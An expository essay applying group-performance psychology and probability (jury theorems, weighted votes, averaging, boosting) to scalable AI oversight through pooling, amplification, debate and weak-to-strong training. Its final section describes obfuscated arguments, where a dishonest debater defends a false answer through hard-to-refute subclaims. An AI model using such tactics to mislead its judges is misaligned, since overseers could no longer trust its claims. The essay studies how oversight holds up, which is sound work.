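# When Groups of Weaker Reasoners Can and Cannot Outperform One Strong Reasoner

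## The question and the terms needed to answer it

Research on group performance compares what people achieve together with what they achieve alone. In 1913 Max Ringelmann reported that each person pulls less weight on average as the group grows. *Group Performance and Leadership* (Schulz-Hardt and Brodbeck, 2012) places this finding at the start of a long line of work. The same comparison now matters for supervising artificial intelligence, where an overseer is a person or model that evaluates another's output. When an AI model is better at a task than the people or cheaper models available to supervise it, developers need a way for these weaker overseers to evaluate it. Several proposals would organise many weaker reasoners to do the work of a strong one.

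Suppose five models each answer 60% of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly, and they have to evaluate the answers of a sixth model, which gets 90% right. If the five vote and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right about 68% of the time. That is eight points better than any single member but 22 points worse than the sixth model, so whether the vote counts as a success depends on which of the two it is compared with.

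### Three comparisons

A group shows weak synergy if it does better than its average member, and strong synergy if it does better than its best member. Supervising a more capable AI involves a harder comparison, between the group and an outside reasoner stronger than any of its members.

In the example, the average and the best member are equally good, so the vote achieves both weak and strong synergy. If the five members were instead right 50, 55, 60, 65 and 70% of the time, the average would still be 60% and the majority would still be right about 68% of the time. But the best member, at 70%, would outperform the vote, so the vote would achieve only weak synergy.

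Groups often outperform a typical individual but not the best one. In *The Task Space*, Hu, Whiting and colleagues (2026) had people work on 20 tasks, either alone or in groups of three or six. The groups beat a randomly chosen individual in 93% of the experimental conditions and the best individual in 26%. Language models can show the same pattern. In *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) took majority votes among five different models on mathematics, science and general knowledge questions. Their best panel scored 83.2%, about 22 points above its members' average, but its strongest member scored 86.8% alone. Reporting only the 22-point gain would be accurate but would mislead readers about which system to use.

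Another reason the best member is a demanding standard is that we usually learn who it was only after marking the answers. On a short task, the top score is also partly due to luck. An organisation that cannot identify its best member beforehand may reasonably settle for weak synergy.

All these comparisons need a fair baseline. Schulz-Hardt and Brodbeck give the hypothetical example of individuals who pull 100 kg each and groups of four who pull 105 kg. The groups beat the individuals, but four people pulling separately would have pulled 400 kg in total. Psychologists therefore compare an interacting group with a nominal group, which is the same number of people working separately, whose results the experimenter combines. In studies of brainstorming, the experimenter merges the separate lists of ideas and removes duplicates. Interacting groups have hardly ever matched the merged lists, largely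 because only one person can speak at a time.

### Solving and checking

A panel that is right 68% of the time is a poor substitute for a model that is right 90%. But the panel in the example only has to evaluate the model's answers, and an overseer can sometimes recognise an error in work it could not have produced.

How much this helps depends on how the overseer checks. Suppose the stronger model gives 100 answers, 90 right and 10 wrong. If the panel checks by answering each question itself and objecting wherever its vote differs, it objects to about seven of the wrong answers and about 29 of the right ones, so about four in five of its objections are mistaken. These figures are generous to the panel because they assume that the questions the strong model misses are no harder than usual for the weak models.

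Now suppose the overseers can examine the reasoning behind each answer, and this lets them catch eight of the ten errors while wrongly rejecting one in twenty correct answers. They then raise twelve or thirteen objections, of which eight are sound, though their ability to answer the questions unaided may not have changed. A checker's usefulness depends on the share of errors it catches and the share of correct answers it wrongly rejects, and its own score on the questions doesn't reliably predict either.

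Some tasks make checking much easier than solving. Finding the two prime factors of a large number can be very hard, but anyone with a calculator can check a proposed pair by multiplying them. Similarly, a checker can reject a proof after finding one invalid step. Other tasks offer little that can be checked. Fortuna and Bertalanič tested models on Fermi problems, which ask for rough estimates of quantities that are not readily available, and found that letting models revise their estimates after seeing those of other models did not help. They attribute this to the lack of intermediate steps that a model could verify.

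An experiment with people suggests that rejecting a wrong answer can be easier than recognising a right one. *Collective Versus Individual Induction* (Laughlin, VanderStoep and Hollingshead, 1991) compared four-person groups with four people working independently on problems that required inferring a rule from examples. The groups did as well as the second-best individual at finding correct hypotheses, and as well as the best individual at avoiding hypotheses that the evidence had already ruled out. This makes sense because anyone can point to an example that contradicts a bad hypothesis, whereas a correct rule and a wrong one may both fit every example seen so far. However, these people were judging their peers' ideas, and a much stronger reasoner would presumably make fewer errors that a single counterexample would expose.

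Psychologists describe this variation with a scale that runs from intellective to judgmental tasks. An intellective task, such as an algebra problem, has a demonstrably correct answer. A judgmental task, such as choosing the best painting for a prize, has no such answer to compare the jury's verdict with. Many tasks lie in between. Tasks along the scale vary in demonstrability, meaning how easily a member who has the right answer can show the others that it is right. Demonstrability depends partly on what the others know.

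A correct answer may therefore exist without being demonstrable to the group. *Group Problem Solving*, a University of Oregon course outline, includes tasks with expert-defined answers among intellective tasks. A group of laypeople given such a task may have no better way to evaluate an answer than to ask who gave it. Overseers of a more capable AI could be in the same position on questions that are objective for an expert.

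### Steiner's task types and process loss

In a 1972 book, the social psychologist Ivan Steiner set out the most widely used scheme for sorting group tasks. He asked whether members can divide a task into parts (a divisible task) or must all do the same thing (a unitary one), and whether the aim is to produce as much as possible or to get something right. His third question, the most important here, was how the members' contributions combine into a group result.

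The table applies each combination rule to five members who score 2, 5, 6, 8 and 9 out of 10 when they work alone.

| Task type | Group result | Example | Result for 2, 5, 6, 8, 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | Sum of the contributions | Pulling a load | 30 |
| Compensatory | Average of the contributions | Guessing an animal's weight | 6 |
| Disjunctive | Best contribution | Solving a mathematics problem | 9 |
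| Conjunctive | Worst contribution | Climbing a mountain roped together | 2 |
| Discretionary | Whatever the group decides | Choosing between a vote and an expert's opinion | Depends on the choice |

Schulz-Hardt and Brodbeck's list of Steiner's 1972 task types leaves out compensatory tasks, while Fortuna and Bertalanič cite the same book for them. The compensatory row needs care because averaging scores is different from averaging estimates. If two people guess 80 and 120 and the true value is 100, each misses by 20, but their average is exactly right. A group that averages estimates can therefore beat its best member, even though the average of its members' scores cannot exceed the best score.

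Each rule gives a figure for what a group could achieve if it used its members perfectly, and Steiner compared this potential with what the group does achieve. Jorgensen (1973), in *Group size*, a dissertation with Steiner on its committee, quotes the equation from a 1966 paper of Steiner's:

Actual productivity = potential productivity − losses due to faulty process

The last term, process loss, covers failures of coordination, as when a group overlooks its best idea, and failures of motivation, as when members leave the effort to others. Later psychologists added the term "process gain" because working together can also make individuals try harder or think better.

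Suppose the five members in the table work together and score 7. On a disjunctive task, they have lost two points, because the best member could have scored 9 alone. Compared with the members' average of 6, the same score is a gain of one point. On a conjunctive task, where the potential is 2, it is a gain of five. A figure for process loss is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which rule produced the potential.

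Jorgensen gives a formula for a group's potential on disjunctive tasks. If a proportion *q* of individuals cannot answer a question, a group of *n* people drawn at random contains at least one who can with probability 1 − *q*ⁿ. For the five models in the opening example, with *q* = 0.4, this probability is about 99%, compared with 90% for the model they are evaluating. Their vote is right 68% of the time, so voting falls about 31 percentage points short of their potential.

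Having the right answer somewhere in the group is less encouraging than it looks, because the group still has to identify it. On a yes-or-no question, one of any two models that disagree must be right, even if both are guessing at random. Schulz-Hardt and Brodbeck describe a 1954 study by Torrance of three-person military aircrews that shows how people can fail to recognize the right answer. About one crew in ten failed to adopt the correct solution when the pilot, who had the highest status, had found it before the discussion, compared with a third of crews when the gunner, who had the lowest status, had found it.

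Steiner's equation does not predict how large process losses will be. Jorgensen tested the model by giving eight multiple-choice questions to individuals and to groups of two, three, five and seven. Larger groups scored higher, as the formula for potential implies. But process losses stayed roughly constant, although Jorgensen had expected them to grow with group size. Jorgensen concluded that psychologists would have to learn more about these losses before the model could predict performance well. Without that knowledge, the equation mostly just names the difference between a group's measured potential and its measured performance.

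A task's type depends at least as much on the rule for combining contributions as on the problem itself. Fortuna and Bertalanič make this explicit when they apply the scheme to AI, and their Fermi problems illustrate it. They asked small open-weight models for 30 estimates per question. Averaging the 30 gave an answer within a factor of ten of the truth on 33.4% of questions, barely better than the 31.6% for a single estimate. On 57.3% of questions, at least one of the 30 was that close. With the same problems and estimates, then, a compensatory rule gains almost nothing from the extra estimates, while a disjunctive rule would gain a good deal if there were a way to tell which estimate to pick. Some of the 57.3% must reflect scatter, since enough varied guesses will include a close one by chance.

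### Four ways to organise weaker overseers

**Pooling** combines separate answers from several overseers by a vote, an average or a weighted formula. The members need not communicate, so a pool amounts to a nominal group with a combination rule. Averaging numbers is compensatory. Voting is harder to classify. Fortuna and Bertalanič call it disjunctive because it is used for problems where one correct member could be enough, but a lone correct member loses the vote.

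**Amplification** splits a hard question into easier ones, gives these to limited workers and combines their answers into an answer to the original. The task must be divisible, and it becomes conjunctive whenever the final answer depends on every part being right. If five steps are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, all five are right only 59% of the time. But dividing the work can also make the group less dependent on its weakest members. Schulz-Hardt and Brodbeck note that the strongest climbers in a team can go ahead and fix ropes for the rest. Similarly, amplification could give the hardest parts to the best workers, or have someone check each part before the next one builds on it.

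In **debate**, two strong models argue for opposing answers and a weaker judge decides between them. Each debater is meant to point out flaws in the other's case that the judge would not have found alone. This differs from a discussion in which several models exchange answers until they agree. The usual baseline for debate is consultancy, in which one model argues for one answer before the judge. Debate resembles a disjunctive task because only one debater needs to present the right answer, provided the judge recognises it. The debaters' strength raises the group's potential, and any process loss depends heavily on the judge.

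**Weak-to-strong training** uses a weaker model to label examples and then trains a stronger model on those labels. Developers hope that the stronger model will learn the intended task without copying the weaker model's mistakes. Steiner's scheme fits this method least well, since the two models never work on an answer together. The closest type is compensatory, because training averages over many labels. Random mistakes tend to cancel, but a mistake the weaker model makes every time appears in the labels as part of the task.

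## What probability theory says about votes, averages and weighted panels

### Condorcet's jury theorem

The five models in the opening example do better by voting because of a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, published in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives a modern statement. A group of *n* people votes on a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. Each member is right with the same probability *p*, and their successes are independent. If *p* is above one half, the majority becomes more reliable as the group grows (in odd numbers, to avoid ties), and its probability of being right approaches 1. The formula adds up the chances of every outcome in which more than half the votes are correct:

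P(majority right) = Σ C(*n*, *k*) *p*ᵏ (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, over all *k* greater than *n*/2

Here C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* voters out of *n*.

When three voters are each right 60% of the time, their majority is right 64.8% of the time. Adding the second and third voters changes the outcome only if they both disagree with the first. They correct a wrong vote with probability 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 14.4% and overturn a right one with probability 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 9.6%, a net gain of 4.8 percentage points. In a larger group, two new voters can change the outcome only when a single vote separates the sides, which happens less often as the group grows. Eleven voters are right about 75% of the time, and it takes about 40 to equal one reasoner who is right 90% of the time.

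If *p* is below one half, harmful reversals outnumber helpful ones, so every extra pair of voters makes the group worse. The table gives the majority's accuracy for both cases and for a mixed case, in which members are right 70% of the time on three-quarters of the questions and 30% of the time on the rest.

| Voters | Each right 60% of the time | Each right 40% of the time | Mixed (60% on average) |
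|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% | 60% |
| 3 | 65% | 35% | 64% |
| 5 | 68% | 32% | 67% |
| 11 | 75% | 25% | 71% |
| 41 | 90% | 10% | 75% |

The mixed case matters because real voters are rarely independent. Even if a secret ballot stops them from influencing one another, they may have heard the same misleading witness, learned the same concepts or sat in the same overheated room. One way to try to repair Condorcet's jury theorem is to sort questions by these shared influences and assume independence only within each type. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this rarely works, because a sorting fine enough to make independence plausible will almost inevitably produce some types of question on which members are usually wrong. On those questions, adding members makes the majority more likely to be wrong.

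In the mixed case, a large panel is almost certain to get the ordinary questions right and the misleading ones wrong, so its accuracy can never exceed 75%. But a panel of five scores only one or two percentage points below an independent panel of the same size. A developer who tested five overseers could easily miss that difference and then expect 40 of them to reach 90%.

The Encyclopedia's preferred version of the theorem replaces Condorcet's competence assumption with a weaker one. Members' competence must exceed 50% by any given amount at least as often as it falls short of 50% by that amount. Under this assumption, larger groups still do better than smaller ones, but they don't become infallible.

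### The effective number of votes

Error correlation, *r*, measures how strongly members tend to be right or wrong on the same questions. It is 0 if their errors are independent and 1 if they always succeed and fail together. Kohli's *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) and work by Fortuna and Bertalanič both use a formula from survey statistics to convert *r* into an equivalent number of independent votes.

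Score each vote 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and write *v* for the variance of one score, which is *p*(1 − *p*). The variance of the total score of *n* voters contains *n* variances of size *v* and *n*(*n* − 1) covariances of size *rv*. Dividing by *n*² gives the variance of the share of correct votes:

variance = *v*(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) / *n*

For *m* independent voters the variance would be *v*/*m*. The two are equal when

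*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

and this *m* is the effective number of votes. Five voters with a correlation of 0.5 have about 1.7 effective votes. As *n* grows, *m* approaches 1/*r*, so at this correlation even a thousand voters have fewer than two.

The effective number of votes does not determine the panel's accuracy, even with Condorcet's formula, because it measures only how much the share of correct votes varies from question to question. The majority is wrong when that share falls below one half, and the variance alone does not determine how often this happens. In the mixed case above, *r* is 1/8, so the panel can never have more than eight effective votes, and its accuracy levels off at 75%. Now take members who are right about 51% of the time on four-fifths of the questions and about 95% of the time on the rest. They also average 60%, and *r* is again 1/8. But they are right more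 often than wrong on both types of question, so a large enough panel of them will be right almost every time. Kohli found a similar pattern among nine AI judges, whose effective number of votes stayed between 2.0 and 2.5 across several tests while the panel's accuracy ranged from 69% to 93%.

According to *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin, 2026), a majority vote gets every question right exactly when fewer than half the members are wrong on each one. If three members are each wrong on a different third of the questions, each is right only 67% of the time, but two of the three are right on any given question, so the vote is always right. A panel therefore does better when its members' mistakes fall on different questions than when their mistakes are independent.

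### Repeated samples from one model

A developer with only one overseer model can ask it the same question many times and take the most common answer. The samples for any single question are independent, because each is a fresh draw from the same probabilities, but they all come from the same model.

Suppose a model answering some question gives one particular wrong answer 45% of the time, the right answer 35% of the time, and various other answers 20% of the time. Over thousands of samples the shares settle near these figures, so the wrong answer almost always wins the vote, even though a single sample would be right 35% of the time. If instead the right answer has 35% and no wrong answer has more than 20%, the vote will almost always be right, even though most of the samples are wrong.

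Fortuna and Bertalanič prove the general result by comparing the right answer with one rival at a time. Each sample counts as +1 if it gives the right answer, −1 if it gives the rival and 0 otherwise. The average count approaches the difference between the two probabilities, so with enough samples, whichever answer the model is more likely to give will win. Extra samples make the model's most probable answer easier to identify, but they cannot change which answer that is. Fortuna and Bertalanič also used this result to predict the accuracy of actual votes, and their predictions were off by about half a percentage point on average.

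They also show that, on questions with two possible answers, voting over an unlimited number of samples can raise or lower a model's average accuracy *p* by at most 2*p*(1 − *p*)(1 − *r*), where *r* is the correlation between samples across questions. For a model that is right 60% of the time, with *r* at 0.8, the limit is 9.6 percentage points.

### Giving better members more weight

Giving every member an equal vote can make a group less accurate than its expert. Suppose one member is right 90% of the time, four others are right 60% of the time, and their errors are independent. The majority is right if the expert and at least two of the others are right (0.9 × 0.821), or if the expert is wrong and at least three of the others are right (0.1 × 0.475). The total is 78.6%, more than 11 points below the expert's accuracy alone.

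In 1982 the economists Shmuel Nitzan and Jacob Paroush worked out the best weights for independent voters. If the two answers are equally likely beforehand and the two possible mistakes are equally bad, each vote should count in proportion to the logarithm of the member's odds of being right:

weight = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*))

The rule follows from Bayes' theorem. A vote from someone who is right 60% of the time multiplies the odds on the answer it supports by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, while a vote from the expert multiplies them by 9. Taking logarithms turns the multiplications into additions, so each vote's weight is the logarithm of its multiplier. Someone who guesses at random gets a weight of zero, and someone who is usually wrong gets a negative one.

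In the example, the expert's weight is 2.20 and each of the four others has a weight of 0.41. Their combined weight is 1.62, so the expert prevails even when all four disagree with the expert, and the best rule is to follow the expert alone. It would take six such members, all in agreement, to outvote the expert. A panel of the expert and six others, weighted in the best way, is right 90.1% of the time, only 0.1 percentage points more often than the expert alone.

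Weighting helps more when members are closer in ability. The earlier panel, whose members are right 50, 55, 60, 65 and 70% of the time, had 68% accuracy with equal votes, which is worse than its best member. With the best weights, the panel follows its 70% member unless the 55, 60 and 65% members all disagree with that member. These weights raise its accuracy to 72%, enough for strong synergy.

The same arithmetic applies when weak models judge a strong one. If all five models in the opening example reject the sixth model's answer to a yes-or-no question, they multiply the odds against it by 1.5⁵, or about 7.6, which is less than the 9 to 1 odds in its favour. The chance that the answer is right falls from 90% to about 54%, so a unanimous objection is a good reason to examine the answer more closely but a poor reason to reverse it. If the five models tend to make the same mistakes, their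 objection is even weaker evidence.

To use these weights, an organisation must measure each member's accuracy on questions whose answers it already has. Accuracy on those questions may not predict accuracy on harder ones. The formula also assumes that members err independently, and reweighting does little to correct the errors they share. Kohli found a gap between the AI judges' accuracy and what independent judges of the same quality would have achieved. Established weighting methods closed at most 11% of that gap, even when given the correct answers.

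### Averaging estimates

When a group averages its estimates, only some of the errors cancel out. Write each estimate as the truth plus a bias *b* that all members share, plus a personal deviation with variance *s*². If the deviations are independent, the expected squared error of the average of *n* estimates is

*b*² + *s*²/*n*

Suppose everyone tends to guess 10 kg too high, and individual deviations from that shared error have a standard deviation of 20 kg. The typical error (the square root of the expected squared error) is about 22 kg for one person, 14 kg for the average of four and 10.2 kg for the average of a hundred. It never falls below 10 kg, however many guesses are averaged. If the deviations are correlated, the effective number of votes replaces *n*, and averaging also leaves some of the scatter.

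This explains why averaging helped so little on the Fermi problems in the previous section. Fortuna and Bertalanič found that about 87% of a model's squared error, on a log scale, came from a bias that recurred every time the model answered the same question, so taking more samples could not have removed it.

There is also an identity that holds for any set of estimates, whether or not they are independent:

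squared error of the average = average squared error of the members − variance of their estimates

The social scientist Scott Page calls this the diversity prediction theorem, with the variance as the measure of diversity. Take a true value of 100 and guesses of 98, 110 and 122. The guesses average 110, so the group's squared error is 100. The members' squared errors are 4, 100 and 484, which average 196, and subtracting the variance of the guesses, 96, gives the group's 100. Since a variance can't be negative, the group's squared error is never larger than the average of its members' squared errors, and it is smaller whenever members disagree. A majority vote has no such guarantee, as the panel of voters who are right 40% of the time shows. Nor does averaging guarantee that the group does as well as its best member, who in this example misses by 2 while the group misses by 10.

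More varied guesses help a group only if they don't make its members too much less accurate. If the third person guesses 134 instead of 122, the variance rises from 96 to 224, but the average squared error rises even more, from 196 to 420, and the group misses by 14 instead of 10.

### The Hong-Page theorem

Page also made a bolder claim about diversity among people searching for a solution together. In *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004), Hong and Page argued that a team picked at random can beat a team of the best individuals.

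Their evidence begins with a simulation that placed 2,000 points in a circle and gave each a random value between 0 and 100. An agent is a list of three step lengths, each between 1 and 20. It looks ahead by each step in turn, moves whenever it finds a higher value, and stops when none of its steps reaches one. In a team, each agent starts where the last one stopped, and they take turns until none can find a higher value. Over 50 trials, teams of the ten best agents reached an average value of 93.5, and teams of ten random agents reached 96.1.

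The random agents were not much weaker than the best ones. In one run with steps of up to 12, the best agent scored 87.3 alone and the worst scored 84.3. The simulation therefore shows that variety can make up for a small difference in ability, but not whether it can make up for a large one.

Hong and Page then proved a theorem with four main assumptions:

- Every agent finishes at a solution at least as good as the one it started from.
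- No agent finds the best solution from every starting point.
- At every solution except the best, at least one agent moves on.
- One agent has a higher average score than all the others.

Agents are drawn from a finite set of types, and the same type can come up repeatedly. Under these conditions, there is some team size at which a random team outperforms the best agents from a much larger draw. A large random team will include every type, so it always finds the best solution. When the draw is large enough, its top performers are all copies of the single best agent, and a team of copies gets stuck wherever that agent does.

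In 2014 the mathematician Abigail Thompson argued in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* that the theorem was false as stated and trivial once corrected. It fails if two solutions can have the same value, because agents may then move back and forth between them without improving. Ruling out ties fixes this, but the theorem then nearly restates its assumptions. Thompson illustrates this with six agents, picked by rolling a die. Fifty rolls almost certainly pick every agent at least once, while the best 50 picks from 10,000 rolls are all copies of the top agent. The theorem thus compares all the agents working together with one agent working alone, and it assumes that the full group always succeeds and that no single agent always does. Real job applicants are not identical copies of one another, so the theorem doesn't help an employer choose among them.

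Hong and Page had already acknowledged that the identical copies came from their simplified, finite version. They wrote that in a more general version, the best performers become similar but not identical. This answers part of the objection, but whether the members of a particular team of top performers are too similar is then an empirical question.

Thompson also rejected the simulation as evidence for diversity. It does not satisfy the theorem's assumptions, and when Thompson built teams with the highest possible diversity scores, they did worse than the median of 200 random teams. Thompson concluded that the random teams succeeded because of randomness.

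Among the agents that Thompson lists from one run, the ten best had only 10 different step lengths between them, while a sample team of ten random agents had 19 of the possible 20. A team stops only at a point that none of its steps can improve, so the random team had far fewer places to get stuck. Variety seems to have helped, but Hong and Page's diversity score measures it badly because it compares lists position by position. It treats 5, 6, 9 and 9, 5, 6 as completely different, even though both agents use the same steps and get stuck at the same points.

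Later work is mostly about when the effect should occur. According to *Does (mis)communication mitigate the upshot of diversity?*, random groups tend to be more varied than groups of experts when a problem has many misleading local peaks and there are many possible ways to search. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* replicates Hong and Page's models and concludes that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that these models can't reliably show when.

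*Ability and Diversity of Skills* (Geller and Misiurewicz, 2023) offers a model that avoids teams of clones. Each agent has several skills and a certain chance of making progress with each, but only some skills are useful for a given problem. Suppose two agents each have two skills out of a possible 20, and a 50% chance of making progress with any skill that applies. On a hard problem for which only one skill is useful, a pair with the same two skills makes progress 7.5% of the time, and a pair with four different skills 10%. Raising the matching pair's chance per skill to 70% brings it to only 9.1%. On easy problems, the more able pair does better. Both ability and diversity help in this model, and which matters more depends on how hard the problem is.

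In Hong and Page's model, every agent sees the exact value of each point it examines, so the team never mistakes a worse solution for a better one. This is the model's most important feature for oversight, though the dispute over diversity tends to obscure it. The model can therefore support having varied agents search for solutions when checking is easy, but it has no bearing on whether varied overseers can judge an answer whose quality they can't see.

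### Boosting

A developer can train the members of a panel to be good at different things. Boosting, a machine-learning method, uses this idea to combine many weak learners, each only slightly better than chance, into a strong one. Robert Schapire proved in 1990 that this is possible whenever a learning method can beat chance by a fixed margin on every mix of examples.

Schapire's construction uses three learners, A, B and C. A trains on ordinary examples. B trains on a mix chosen so that A gets exactly half of it right, which forces B to learn something that A has missed. C trains only on examples where A and B disagree. The three then vote. If each is wrong at most 40% of the time on its own mix, the vote is wrong at most 35.2% of the time on ordinary examples. Condorcet's theorem gives the same error rate for three independent voters who are each wrong 40% of the time, but Schapire's result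 comes from the choice of training examples and does not require independence. Treating the trio as a single learner and repeating the procedure lowers the maximum error to about 28%, and further repetitions bring it as close to zero as desired.

Later versions train a long sequence of learners and take a weighted vote of them all. Each new learner concentrates on the examples that earlier ones still get wrong, as Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues explain. In AdaBoost, the best-known version, the weights are much like Nitzan and Paroush's: each is proportional to the log-odds of the learner's success on its own mix of examples. If every learner beats chance by a margin *g*, the vote's error on the training examples after *T* rounds is at most e^(−2*g*²*T*). For learners that are right 60% of the time, this limit falls to 10% after about 115 rounds.

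The members must keep their margin over chance as the examples get harder, which is difficult if the developer keeps reusing the same members. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues show that if no weighted combination of a fixed pool gets every example right, the pool's members must eventually lose that margin. For instance, if the best combination is wrong on 5% of the examples, the members can't all remain 60% accurate on the reweighted examples for more than about 150 rounds. Like a vote, the method fails when every member shares a blind spot.

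Boosting also needs correct labels, because it has to identify each learner's mistakes to train the next learner on them. If a label is wrong, a correct answer counts as a mistake. The example then gains weight, and training pushes later learners harder to reproduce the error. Overseers evaluating a model more capable than themselves are least likely to have correct labels on the questions where they most need help. They can still use boosting on older problems with known answers, but its guarantee covers new questions only if those resemble the old ones.

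## What theory says about splitting problems and judging debates

Voting needs members who can attempt the whole question, and boosting also needs correct labels. Researchers designed amplification and debate for questions where overseers have neither. Both methods replace a hard question with easier ones that a limited person can answer, but they differ in how many of these must be answered correctly.

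### Iterated amplification

Suppose a city has to choose between two designs for a transit system. One person's snap judgement may be poor, and learning from experience could take ten years. But the person can ask which design is more useful, which costs less and what could go wrong with each, and can split those questions again until each is small enough to answer. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, use this example to explain iterated amplification, which trains a model in a repeating cycle:

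1. A person takes a question, breaks off a subquestion and passes it to the current model. After several subquestions, the person combines the model's answers into an answer to the original question.
2. A second model learns to imitate the person's part in this, so that the person doesn't have to work through every example.
3. The main model trains on the combined answers and learns to give them directly, without the splitting.
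4. The cycle starts again, with the improved model answering the subquestions.

At first the model answers at random, so the person can answer only questions that need no help. The model learns to answer those. The person can then answer slightly harder questions by splitting them into ones the model has learned, and the model then learns the harder ones too. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) uses Amp(M) to mean a person answering with access to a model M. M is trained repeatedly to imitate Amp(M).

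In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, researcher Beth Barnes described this as imitating deeper and deeper trees. The first model imitates a person doing small tasks, the next imitates a person who can consult the first model, and so on. Researchers call the ideal end point HCH, short for "humans consulting HCH", in which a person answers with the help of copies of themselves, who can each consult further copies. If each person asks two subquestions, ten rounds of splitting produce 1,024 questions at the bottom.

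The method assumes that a person can coordinate several copies of the model to do better than one copy. Christiano and colleagues point out that this is easier than managing a human team, because the copies can work one after another, they have no rivalries, and even a small gain is enough to train on. But the gains have to continue from one cycle to the next. A hard question must break down into parts that a limited worker can handle, and the worker must also be able to choose the parts and combine the answers.

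A hand-written program split the problems in their experiments, so the experiments did not test whether people can do this. One task was to follow an item through repeated reshufflings of 64 items. This task is easy to split, because you can find where the item lands after 32 shuffles by finding where it lands after 16, and then where that position leads after 16 more. On five tasks of this sort, the model learned almost as fast as one trained on correct answers. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 demonstrations of splitting, whereas ordinary training took tens of millions of correct answers.

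### When every part must be right

If workers answer each of the 1,024 questions at the bottom of the tree (its leaves) correctly 99% of the time, about ten leaves will be wrong on average. If every leaf has to be right, errors are independent, and nobody makes a mistake combining the answers, the tree succeeds with probability 0.99¹⁰²⁴, or about 0.003%. For the tree to succeed 90% of the time, workers would need to answer each leaf correctly 99.99% of the time.

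Christiano and colleagues saw a mild form of this conjunctive problem in their experiments. Accuracy fell slightly from one level of the tree to the next because each answer needed several correct subanswers.

Pooling several workers' answers can prevent many of these failures. If three workers answer each leaf independently and the majority decides, the tree succeeds 74% of the time, and with five workers it succeeds 99% of the time. But copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. If one leaf in a thousand is a question that the workers nearly always get wrong, no amount of voting can raise the tree's success rate above about 36%.

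Some ways of splitting a question tolerate errors in the parts better than others. A wrong estimate of construction noise probably wouldn't change the choice between two transit designs, because the person choosing weighs it against many other considerations. In a proof or a long calculation, one wrong step can invalidate everything that follows.

### Debate

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) introduced debate as a game in which two models take turns making short statements. In one example, the question is where the judge should go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debaters follow one line of argument until they reach a point that the judge can settle, rather than listing everything in favour of each place.

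A debate can reduce how much of a long calculation the judge has to check in the same way. Suppose Alice claims a result for a 1,024-step calculation, and Bob disagrees. Alice states the intermediate result after 512 steps. If her final result is wrong, at least one half contains an error, and Bob says which. Alice then states the midpoint result of that half, and Bob chooses again. After ten rounds, a single step remains, and the judge checks it.

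Alice's argument holds only if all 1,024 steps are right, so Bob can defeat it by showing that one is wrong. Debate thus turns the conjunctive task of making an argument into a disjunctive task for the side attacking it. Speakers in competitive debates lose marks for leaving points unanswered, but Irving and colleagues want the judge to decide against an argument as soon as the opponent has shown one flaw in it.

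A judge who checks single steps with 99% reliability will then be right 99% of the time, provided that the debate ends at the right step. Whether it does depends on how well Bob can locate the error. If he picks the half containing the error 99% of the time in each of the ten rounds, he reaches it 90% of the time, but if he can only guess, he reaches a lone error about 0.1% of the time. The proposal therefore depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie, which Irving and colleagues call its central claim and regard as a question for experiments.

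### What a limited judge can decide in principle

Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a polynomial-time algorithm, meaning one whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. They then worked out which yes-or-no questions this judge could settle. Working alone, it can settle the questions in a class called P. If one model may supply evidence for the judge to check, such as the factors of a number, it can settle those in NP. With two debaters and enough rounds, it can settle every question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if solving them takes exponentially long.

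The proof relies on the fact that any PSPACE problem can be rewritten as a game in which Alice and Bob alternate moves before a judge. The answer to the problem is yes exactly when Alice, moving first, can always respond so that the judge finally approves, whatever moves Bob makes. If both play perfectly, the player defending the right answer wins.

Debate can help a judge check a claim about more numbers than anyone could list, such as how many primes there are up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰. Alice states the total and the total for the lower half. Bob says which half she has miscounted, and they repeat the process on that half. After 1,000 rounds, they disagree about a single number, and the judge can test whether it is prime.

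In theory, amplification can solve the same problems as debate, because a tree of polynomial depth can also solve exactly the problems in PSPACE. But debates can be shorter. Suppose the judge can compare any two holiday destinations. A debate can then find the best of a thousand in two statements, because Alice names a destination and loses if Bob can name a better one. A tree that compares destinations in pairs needs ten levels.

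The theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, and that the judge never errs. Irving and colleagues described it as an analogy and did not expect real systems to solve every problem in PSPACE. The theorem depends heavily on the assumption about the debaters. In the prime-counting debate, for example, Bob has to know the true count for each half to say which one is wrong.

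### Obfuscated arguments

In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano report on people debating physics questions under rules like these. A dishonest debater could often build an argument that both sides knew was wrong, though neither could find the error.

They illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number published as a factoring challenge. Fast tests show that it has prime factors without revealing what they are. A dishonest debater can still claim that it has none, by picking a number X and arguing that there are no prime factors below X and none above it. The honest debater knows that one of these statements is false, but saying which would require progress towards factoring the number. If the dishonest debater splits each range further, the honest one faces the same difficulty every time.

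Barnes and Christiano doubted that this example would fool a judge, because checking a huge range of possible factors looks much harder than running a quick test. They worried more about a general strategy in which a debater defends a wrong answer by choosing a related subclaim that would support it and that has about an even chance of being true anyway. The debater argues for the subclaim in the same way, and repeats this until they are either defending something true or have gathered enough false assumptions to support almost anything. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, the strategy worked for every physics question they had been studying.

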